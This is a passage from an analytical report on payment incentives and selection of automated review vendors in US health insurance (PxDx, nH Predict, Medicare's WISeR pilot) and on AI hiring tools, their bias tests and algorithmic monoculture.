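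PxDx also shows that an insurer can get similar results without buying from a vendor, and the savings went straight to Cigna. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review, and its staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. They also noted that it would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. Spending a few hundred dollars to review each claim properly would have made little sense when a denial saved $135, but cheap batch denials made refusing the claims profitable.

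The idea did spread from one insurer to another, though not through procurement. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team behind PxDx, said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare before Cigna hired him to help find savings. Muney argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", rejected the claim that its doctors deny claims without examining them, and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also said PxDx cannot stop anyone from getting treatment, because the review happens afterwards. A patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay for that treatment.

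### naviHealth and nH Predict

NaviHealth reviews post-hospital care for several Medicare Advantage insurers. It began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, bought it in May 2020. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests for such care in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The insurer's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019.

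The timing suggests that naviHealth made UnitedHealthcare stricter, but UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of its review, and the pandemic had temporarily changed some admission rules. By contrast, CVS's denial rate for this kind of care stayed fairly stable, while the number of requests it put through prior authorization grew by 57.5 percent and its membership grew by about 40 percent. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals. The subcommittee had no evidence of how much Humana used predictive technology for denials.

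NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility and how much help they will need afterwards. UnitedHealth Group told a federal court in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that naviHealth does not use these estimates to deny care. It said that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't refuse it, and that doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who decide without relying on nH Predict.

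But the company also told the court that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. At each review, the coordinator either authorises more days or refers the case to a physician, who may end coverage. A prediction of early discharge can therefore lead to an earlier review and an earlier chance of denial, even if the physician never sees the prediction. This is similar to EviCore's threshold, except that it affects when a review takes place. UnitedHealth says the coordinator makes the final choice of date using clinical judgement.

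Coordinators may not have felt free to depart from the algorithm. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a critical account of the industry, describes a 2023 target to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For one patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, the margin would be about four hours.

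More recent figures make it doubtful that nH Predict explains the high rate of refused admissions. UnitedHealth says coordinators have not used it in prior authorization since May 2023, yet UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facility admissions was 12.9 percent in June 2024, slightly above the 12.6 percent of 2022. UnitedHealth also says naviHealth doesn't use it at all for rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, but naviHealth's denial rates for these were 68 percent and 73 percent that month, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Strict guidelines, financial pressure or a different mix of patients could produce such rates without any algorithm.

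These figures cover only requests for admission. The main dispute over nH Predict concerns patients who were already in a nursing facility when their coverage ended, and comparable figures for them are not public. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare for the yearly number of notices ending coverage and the results of appeals against them.

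A lawsuit over these terminations, named for Gene Lokken, is under way in Minnesota. Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, which also makes it doubtful that laws like SB 1120 protect Medicare Advantage patients. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its insurance contract that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a verdict may not settle how many denials were medically wrong.

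The lawsuit could still reveal why the denials happened. In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the goals behind nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the pay and evaluation of care coordinators since 2017. The company does not have to hand over the source code or data. Documents on the design goals could support or weaken the instruction explanation, and the pay records could show whether staff had a personal incentive to shorten stays.

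The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, they tried to stop UnitedHealth from adding a late defence based on the premiums it had filed with regulators. The plaintiffs want part of those premiums back, arguing that members overpaid for a review they didn't get.

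### The "90 percent error rate"

Much of the publicity about nH Predict repeats the claim that it is wrong 90 percent of the time. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model "has a 90% error rate". According to Healthcare Finance News, the complaint bases the figure on appeals to federal administrative law judges, who reverse about 90 percent of these denials that come before them. Potter likewise traces the number to the share of challenged denials that patients eventually won.

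So the 90 percent is how often patients win if they appeal, or perhaps only if they reach a judge. Judges hear Medicare Advantage appeals at the third level, after the insurer and an independent reviewer have each had a chance to reverse the denial. Finding the algorithm's own error rate would require comparing its predicted stays with how long patients needed care.

The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If 10,000 patients received denials, 20 would appeal and, at the 90 percent reversal rate, 18 would win. The other 9,980 denials would not be reviewed on appeal, and the 90 percent rate is almost no evidence of how many of them were wrong.

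### Reading the appeal figures

Appeals against denied admissions are more common. The inspector general of the US health department studied requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024 and found that the insurers denied 12 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of these denials. The insurers reversed 95 percent of those appealed, and UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent.

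Per 1,000 requests, this means 120 denials, about 22 appeals and 21 reversals. As with Medicare Advantage denials in general, these figures don't establish how many of the denials were wrongful. The share could be 21 percent, if only 25 were wrongful and 21 of those patients appealed, or 95 percent, if the appealed denials were typical of the rest.

A reversal rate also depends on how the insurer handles appeals, since the insurer decides the first one. An insurer that grants almost every appeal will have a very high reversal rate. An equally strict insurer that upholds its own mistakes will look more accurate. When ProPublica asked about PxDx, Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, described the economics of granting appeals: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

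Reversal rates vary by type of care and by insurer. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 43 percent of appealed denials for rehabilitation facilities and 36 percent for long-term acute care hospitals. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14 percent at one insurer to 86 percent at another. A lower reversal rate doesn't mean the original denials were more accurate, because the patients who appeal may differ and insurers may defend denials of expensive care harder.

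AHIP, the insurers' association, objects that the inspector general ignored missing paperwork as a cause of denials, along with evidence of poor quality and wasteful spending in care after hospital stays. Some reversals probably do follow a missing document rather than a bad medical judgement, but those patients still had to wait for care that the insurer eventually approved.

In the nursing facility data, naviHealth handled half of all requests and refused 14 percent. Insurers that did their own reviews refused 11 percent, and other outside companies refused 9 percent, so outsourcing does not always make review stricter. NaviHealth was the strictest of the three and had the most business, as sorting would predict. But UnitedHealth owns naviHealth and can send it work whether or not it would win an open competition, and one month of data can't show whether strict vendors were gaining clients.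 NaviHealth's patients may also have differed from the others.

Some of the pressure to refuse care may come from the insurers themselves. According to the Medicare Rights Center, for-profit plans refused nursing facility care more often than non-profit plans, and the inspector general suggested that financial incentives may be part of the reason. An insurer saves money when it replaces a nursing facility stay with cheaper care at home, whether it reviews the care itself or hires another company to do so.

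HHS OIG recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor that reviewed the request. Medicare's administrators neither agreed nor disagreed. With several years of such data and doctors' reviews of a random sample of denials, researchers could test for sorting.

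## Medicare's WISeR pilot: AI vendors paid from averted spending

Insurers rarely publish the terms on which they hire companies to review care, but the US government has done so for a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Since January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has used the pilot to pay AI vendors a share of the spending they prevent in traditional Medicare. A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has also led CMS to release contracts, status reports and warning letters.

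The pilot covers six states, with one vendor in each. According to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), Cohere Health reviews requests in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. Technical problems delayed the effective start from January 1 to January 15. The pilot is due to run through 2031.

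Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, counts 13 services under review, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of neck vertebrae, and skin substitutes used to cover wounds that won't heal. CMS tried to leave out services where a delay could endanger the patient.

Doctors can ask for approval before they treat a patient. If they treat first, Medicare holds the claim until the vendor has checked the medical records. The vendor applies Medicare's existing coverage rules either way. It may let AI approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal. This safeguard has the same limits as the one at EviCore.

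### The government's case

In its notice of the pilot, CMS (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is wasteful. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing more. Unneeded treatment can also injure people. CMS cites a study estimating that providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients.

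Some evidence suggests that Medicare can require prior authorization without hurting patients. When it did so for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, evaluators found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But Medicare's regular contractors reviewed those requests, and Medicare pays them for the cost of doing so. The ambulance results therefore support prior authorization more than they support paying reviewers out of the savings.

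KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. That year, they made up 83 percent of spending on the services chosen for the pilot. Investigators had found unusual billing and several cases of fraud.

Most of that growth came from prices, which prior authorization doesn't control. The average payment per treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200. In January 2026 CMS separately set a national rate of about $127 per square centimetre for most skin substitutes, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects the new rate to cut spending on them by nearly 90 percent.

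Spending on the other services in the pilot grew only 6.6 percent in five years, though slow growth doesn't rule out substantial waste. These other services affect the most patients. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the pilot's services in 2024. Nationally, 86 percent of people who received any of these services were treated for back, neck or joint pain, and only 9 percent received skin substitutes. KFF expects the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year.

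### How a refusal becomes a payment

CMS pays nothing for an approval. For a refusal, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out four steps:

1. **Regional benchmark.** CMS works out the average amount it paid for visits that included the service in that state over the previous 12 months. It adjusts this to current prices and leaves out the patient's share.
2. **Discount.** CMS reduces the benchmark by the share of claims for that service that its regular contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. Medicare would have saved that money without the vendor.
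3. **Payment rate.** The vendor's share is 25 percent of what remains.
4. **Quality multiplier.** A vendor that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points gets its full share. It gets 95 percent of that share if it earns 60 to 84 percent of the points, and 90 percent if it earns fewer.

As a formula:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 0.25 × quality multiplier

If the benchmark for an injection is $2,000 and the discount is 3 percent, a vendor with a high quality score earns $485 for refusing the injection, and a vendor with the lowest possible score earns $436.50. When a doctor gives the treatment first and the vendor then rejects the claim, CMS uses the amount on the claim instead of the benchmark.

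The vendor gets at most one payment for the same patient, service and provider, however many times the provider resubmits the request within 120 days. It gets none if it approves a resubmission in that period or if someone successfully appeals the denied claim. If the appeal succeeds after CMS has paid the vendor, CMS takes the money back. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules encourage accurate first decisions because vendors bear the cost of every resubmission.

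The appeal rule protects fewer patients than it seems to, because a doctor can't appeal a refused request directly. The doctor must first provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. Nerve stimulator treatment cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, and few doctors would want to risk that much on an appeal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, but the vendor keeps its payment if they give up.

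The formula also does not account for what happens to the patient next. If someone who is refused an injection has an expensive operation instead, Medicare may spend more than before and still pay the vendor for the averted injection. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lists extra surgery and new painkiller prescriptions among the things the agency may monitor, but neither reduces the benchmark.

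Because the rate is always 25 percent, vendors earn the most by refusing expensive services. At 2024 prices, refusing a skin substitute would have earned a vendor about $5,300 before the discount, and refusing a stimulator about $4,300. If the skin substitute benchmark falls by 90 percent along with spending, the $5,300 drops to about $530. Vendors would then earn far more by refusing a stimulator than a skin substitute, although stimulators did not cause the rise in spending.

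Vendors can also lose income by approving too many requests. From July 2026, doctors can skip the reviews if they have made at least 10 requests and the vendor has approved at least 90 percent of them. A vendor earns nothing from an exempt doctor's requests, though it also saves the cost of reviewing them. For a doctor with exactly 10 requests, a second refusal prevents the exemption, unless the vendor has chosen a lower threshold. It is unclear whether any vendor has acted on this incentive.

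### Testing the quality cut

The two invented screening vendors, A and B, show how much the quality multiplier can affect vendors' income. B wrongly refuses 50 more patients than A and, after appeals, saves the client $143,000, compared with $98,000 for A. The table gives their income under an illustrative 15 percent share and under WISeR's actual 25 percent, ignoring the discount and assuming that A gets the top quality score.

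| Vendor's share of savings | A | B, no quality cut | B, 10 percent quality cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | $14,700 | $21,450 | $19,305 |
| 25 percent | $24,500 | $35,750 | $32,175 |

B earns more than A even with the largest cut. A saves 31 percent less than B, so B's payment would have to be cut by more than 31 percent for A to earn more. The share of savings that the client pays doesn't change this, because a larger share raises both incomes in proportion. Records that EFF obtained confirm that low quality scores reduce vendors' payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

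The cut also stops growing once a vendor falls below 60 percent of the points, so further wrongful denials do not lower the multiplier. Because the score covers speed as well as accuracy, a fast vendor can make up some of the points it loses through bad decisions.

The table leaves out the vendors' costs, which could change the result. At a 25 percent share, B refuses 50 more requests than A for a lead of $7,675 after the cut, or about $150 per extra refusal. Former insurance executives put the cost of processing a denial at a few hundred dollars, so B could easily lose money by being stricter about $1,000 treatments. But if every treatment cost $17,200, B's lead would be about $2,640 per extra refusal, and ordinary review costs would hardly matter. The formula is therefore most worrying for expensive services.

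In the example, appeals correct one in ten wrongful denials, but WISeR also lets doctors resubmit requests without limit, which is easier than appealing. A 10 percent quality cut would put A ahead only if resubmissions and appeals together corrected more than about 81 percent of wrongful denials.

CMS can also expel a vendor, which is potentially a much stronger threat. Suppose A and B each handle 1,000 such requests every quarter. At the 25 percent rate, A would earn $294,000 over the 12 quarters of the first agreement. B, paying the quality penalty throughout, would need more than nine quarters to earn as much. If CMS expelled B within the first two years, B would have done better by being careful. But CMS would first have to find out that B's denials were wrong. It plans to audit vendors' decisions regularly, and the strength of the threat depends on how many wrongful denials those audits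 catch.

### The first months

In Texas, Cohere approved about 62 percent of requests on first submission and 84 percent after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had not passed at first. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly approved more than 92 percent of requests in 2024. The comparison is rough because CMS chose services for WISeR that it already suspected of waste, and a careful reviewer might well refuse more of them.

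The results look worse in Washington, where EFF reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Virtix and one other vendor together refused more than 20,000 requests.

In Ohio, by contrast, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because CMS had decided not to delay the start. Its online portal, due on January 5, still wasn't working a month later.

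Many patients had to wait for a decision. CMS expects vendors to decide within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Washington patients used to get these procedures within about two weeks, but in a survey of 16 hospitals there, approval alone now took four to eight weeks. Tahir describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who has had spinal injections every quarter for several years. Curry drove to the clinic in February, learned that the injection now needed approval, and had to return about a month later. The two trips took 10 hours.

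CMS noticed some of these problems quickly. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six vendors between January and March:

- Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
- Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients at all.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS saw "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance.
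- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for its portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payments.

CMS later ordered Virtix to produce a plan for meeting its deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

### Technical failure or the effect of the fee?

The payment formula does not explain most of these failures. Innovaccer earned nothing from a request it approved automatically. Genzeon and Zyter couldn't profit from leaving decisions unsent, since vendors earn money only from completed refusals. In Arizona, some doctors with Zyter's approval still didn't get paid because Medicare's computers had not yet issued a tracking number for the claim. The failures look like the result of launching a complicated system six months after announcing it. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of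 the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the trouble had not affected its clinical reviews.

The fee could still have prolonged the delays. A vendor that saves money by hiring too few reviewers risks only a small fee reduction for poor quality, unless CMS withholds its payment.

Virtix's refusals are more likely to reflect the payment incentive, because each one could earn it money. But CMS also lets vendors refuse requests with technical errors or missing documents, and doctors were using the system for the first time. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn what to send. If Virtix refused requests mainly over paperwork, its refusal rate should also fall as doctors learn.

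Vendors earn more by refusing expensive services, so a stronger test would compare complete requests with similarly strong medical evidence and check whether vendors refuse the expensive ones more often. It would also need a comparison group of reviewers who earn no share of the savings, because any reviewer might examine a $17,200 treatment more closely than a cheap one.

The payment incentive also can't explain why the vendors differed so much, since all six are paid under the same formula. One refused most requests, another planned to approve all of them, and a third approved about five in six. Software, staffing and the mix of services probably account for some of this. Medicare spent $674 per person on skin substitutes in Oklahoma in 2024 and $143 in Ohio, so vendors in different states receive different requests. But Ohio's automatic approvals show that some of the variation must come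 from the vendors themselves. The second premise of the selection argument requires this kind of variation. If CMS later keeps or promotes vendors according to their savings, it will have strict and lenient ones to choose from.

### What is known about harm to patients

The clearest reports of harm are about delays. Doctors' offices in Ohio told CMS that patients whose procedures were on hold were calling them in tears because of pain. These comments come from a feedback form, which people with complaints may be more likely to fill in, but several describe the same problem. One patient in Washington needed more than two months to overturn an incorrect denial.

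Much less is known about wrongful denials. As Hanson notes, the warning letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care, and they don't track individual patients. It is also unknown how many of the 20,000 refusals at two vendors were wrongful. Measuring that would require an independent medical review of a random sample, including requests doctors never resubmitted.

### How CMS chose the vendors, and what could win them more work

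The companies could not compete on price, because CMS fixed the payment rate for everyone. CMS invited applications by July 2025 and said it would judge them on completeness and the quality of the answers. On the form, it asked about experience with insurers, clinical staff, data security, AI methods, accreditation and launch plans. It also asked each company to give "a brief savings estimate" for the pilot's services and regions and to explain how it checked its software, but it did not ask for a measured rate of wrongful denials.

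It is not known how much the savings estimates counted in choosing the vendors, but outsiders may now be able to find out. The records released to EFF include applications from 66 companies, six of which won. Researchers could check whether the winners promised more savings than the others, although with only six winners, a small difference could easily be luck.

Earlier competition for insurers' contracts may also have influenced CMS's choice of vendors. CMS wanted companies that had already managed prior authorization for other payers, including Medicare Advantage insurers. If those insurers had favoured vendors that denied more requests, such vendors were already overrepresented in the pool CMS chose from, even if it ignored the savings estimates.

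The first agreement period ends in December 2028 and a second runs for three more years. CMS says it may add vendors, regions and services. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Some of these are more urgent for patients than the current services.

On savings alone, CMS would have good reason to prefer B, the stricter vendor. After paying the 25 percent share, CMS would keep $73,500 of A's savings and $107,250 of B's. Applying the maximum quality cut to B's payment would raise the amount CMS keeps from B to $110,825, so a penalty meant to discourage B's errors would make B even more attractive to CMS.

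CMS's official evaluation is supposed to assess the total cost and quality of care, so the bill for a later operation or hospital stay should count against the pilot. It may also track emergency visits and deaths. These measures would detect serious complications, but they could miss a patient who spends six months in pain without an injection and never goes to hospital. CMS considers it infeasible to assess quality separately for every service, partly because good measures don't exist for all of them.

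CMS will also have trouble isolating the effect of the savings-share fee in its evaluation. It chose the six states partly to compare them with other states that have the same regular contractors. But the comparison states lack both the fee and the new review requirement, so a difference in patients' health could come from either. And because each state has only one vendor, it will be hard to tell whether a vendor denies more requests because it is stricter or because its state has more waste. CMS could learn more by paying some vendors a flat fee, or by having two vendors judge the same sample of requests.

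### Congress and the pilot's future

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO reasoned that the notice substantially affected the rights of patients and doctors. GAO did not decide whether the vendors' refusals were correct.

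The finding gave opponents a faster way to seek repeal, but the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up their resolution. Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the vote followed party lines. But not all Republicans have supported the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare.

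That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill could still end WISeR. If it doesn't, the decision passes to a new Congress on January 3, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

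## Hiring software: rejected applicants whom no one counts

Insurers at least keep a record of the treatments they refuse, and some patients appeal. An applicant rejected by a screening tool usually gets a form letter or no answer, has no right of appeal, and looks for work elsewhere. Numerous surveys have found that more than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Few people have sued over these tools, perhaps because many applicants don't know that software screened them.

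### What employers buy

Some products rank résumés against a job posting. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, sells such a feature, Candidate Skills Match. It compares the skills in the posting with those in the résumé and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). Other products are assessments, in which applicants answer questions or play short games that produce a score. Interview software either records applicants' answers to fixed questions or has an AI agent conduct the interview.

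Employers can easily measure how hiring software affects their own work. They can track time to hire (the number of days it takes to fill a job) and cost per hire (total recruitment spending divided by the number of people hired). They can also count the applicants a tool screens out and ask their recruiters whether they like using it. None of these measures gives any information about the rejected applicants beyond their number.

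Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten identical jobs. Of the applicants, 200 could do the work well, including 60 who have a gap of more than six months in their employment history. Tool E passes 50 applicants to the recruiter. Tool F passes 25 and rejects everyone with a gap. With either tool, four in five of the applicants it passes are good. The recruiter interviews them all, five a day at $100 each, and hires ten good ones.

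| | Tool E | Tool F |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants screened out | 95% | 97.5% |
| Days of interviews | 10 | 5 |
| Interview cost per hire | $500 | $250 |
| Good people hired | 10 | 10 |
| Good applicants with a gap who get an interview (of 60) | 12 | 0 |

The recruiter will probably prefer F, which halves the work and fills the jobs just as well. With only ten jobs, 190 good applicants must miss out under either tool, but F changes which ones do. People with gaps would get about three of the ten jobs under E and none under F.

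The employer would notice the problem if good applicants were scarce. If only 12 people could do the work and four of them had a gap, F could fill at most eight of the ten jobs, and time to hire would increase. These measures therefore protect applicants better where employers struggle to find them than where hundreds of people apply for each job.

Employers do use filters like F's. *Hidden Workers: Untapped Talent* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. About half of the companies filtered out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months, and 88 percent of employers agreed that their process screened out qualified people for highly skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria. But where employers choose the filter themselves, the software rejects these people because it was instructed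 to, even if the employers never meant to lose good applicants.

There is almost no direct evidence that employers choose vendors on these measures. Vendors advertise faster and cheaper hiring, which shows only what they expect buyers to want. Private employers rarely publish the bid scores and error rates that would settle the question. Some employers may not choose a screening tool at all. Workday also sells payroll and other personnel software, and each customer decides whether to switch on the AI features. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a discrimination lawsuit involved a disputed feature of this kind. Among the employers in the plaintiffs' statements, Workday counted 112 that had enabled it and nearly 500 that had not.

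### Past hires, ratings and length of stay

To predict who will be good at a job, a vendor needs a record of who has been good at it. Past hiring decisions are the easiest data to find, but a model trained on them learns the employer's preferences, including any prejudices. The plaintiffs suing Workday allege that it trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

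Manager ratings are closer to job performance, but they depend on the manager and exist only for people who were hired. Length of stay is easy to count and matters to employers because replacing staff costs money. But people may stay because they have few other offers, or leave because of a bad supervisor. A model that predicts long stays could reject the best applicants because they are the most likely to find a better job.

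These proxies can still be useful. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, and found that new employees then stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner, so their judgement did not reliably correct it.

The choice of training method can matter as much as the data, because there is little data about the kinds of people an employer seldom interviews. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman compared two models using recruitment records for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. A standard model favoured applicants who resembled those the company had hired, while an exploring model gave extra credit to applicants about whom it was uncertain. Both models selected applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters had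 picked for interview. But the standard model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, while the exploring model increased diversity. An employer that judged a tool only by how many of its picks were hired could easily buy the standard model.

### Passing the four-fifths rule

Employers in the United States often check for discrimination with the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass. If that rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, regulators generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. If a tool passes 20 percent of men and 17 percent of women, the ratio is 0.85 and the tool meets the rule. If it passes only 14 percent of women, the ratio is 0.7 and the tool fails. The rule is a rough guide, so a court may still find discrimination when the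 ratio is above four-fifths or accept a good reason for the gap when it is below.

The calculation includes nothing about whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Suppose two groups of 500 people apply, and 100 in each would be good at the work:

| Tool | Passed, group 1 | Passed, group 2 | Ratio | Good applicants passed, group 1 (of 100) | Good applicants passed, group 2 (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
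| Picks at random | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| Accurate for group 1 only | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 80 | 20 |
| Accurate for both | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 80 | 70 |

A lottery and the tool that works only for group 1 both get a perfect ratio, although with that tool a good applicant from group 2 is only a quarter as likely to pass as one from group 1. The only tool that fails is the one that finds the most good applicants in group 2. An employer that compared vendors on this ratio alone would rank that tool last, and its vendor could improve the ratio by passing 25 more people from group 2 at random.

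In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in the public claims of 18 vendors that sold assessments of job applicants. The vendors disclosed little about validation, or checking that scores predict performance at work. Some described adjusting their models to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and colleagues warned that equal selection rates could hide a model that predicts well for one group and badly for another. Their review covers marketing from before employers adopted language models, and vendors may have run good tests without publishing them.

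The rule's legal basis is now in dispute. It supports disparate-impact claims, in which an employer can be liable for a policy's unequal results even if it didn't intend them. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 memo in which the US Justice Department argued that the federal guidelines on such claims conflict with civil rights law. In September, 14 state attorneys general replied that the claims remain valid. New York City's audit law also requires a comparison of selection rates, so vendors still have a reason to monitor the ratio whatever the federal government decides.

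### Tests of language models

Many recent tools use a general language model to read résumés. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with names and qualifications varied at random. Among applicants with the same qualifications, the models tended to score women higher than men and Black men lower than white men. At a given score cut-off, the differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. If the favoured group's rate were 20 percent, a gap of 3 points would still pass the four-fifths rule.

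Small changes to the prompt can alter the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective. Instructions to avoid bias no longer worked reliably, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, this time in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. A vendor's test of its model is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave with a particular employer's prompt.

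Language models can also favour applicants for reasons unrelated to race, sex or skill. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The four-fifths rule would not detect this unless use of that model differed between groups.

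A recruiter who makes the final choice may not correct the tool's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time.

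These experiments are good at detecting unequal treatment because the researchers controlled what differed between applicants. They can't show whether the applicants who passed screening would have done the job well. They also tested general models or simulated recommendations, not vendors' finished products, and AI companies have since released newer models.

### Ten employers and one tool

A good applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but this doesn't help if the second employer uses the same tool and the tool makes the same mistake. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for this shared dependence on one system or on systems with common parts.

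Suppose 10,000 good applicants each apply to ten employers, and every employer's tool wrongly rejects 30 percent of them. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.3 multiplied by itself ten times, or about six in a million. If all ten employers share one tool that gives each person the same result everywhere, the chance is 30 percent. Between these extremes, the number depends on how many employers share the tool:

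| Employers that share one tool | Good applicants whom all ten employers reject |
|---|---|
| None | fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 270 |
| 9 | 900 |
| 10 | 3,000 |

Each employer wrongly rejects 3,000 good applicants in every row, so it can't see the difference in its own figures. Sorting can therefore do harm even if the winning vendor is no worse than its competitors. The harm grows fastest when the last few employers give up their own methods.

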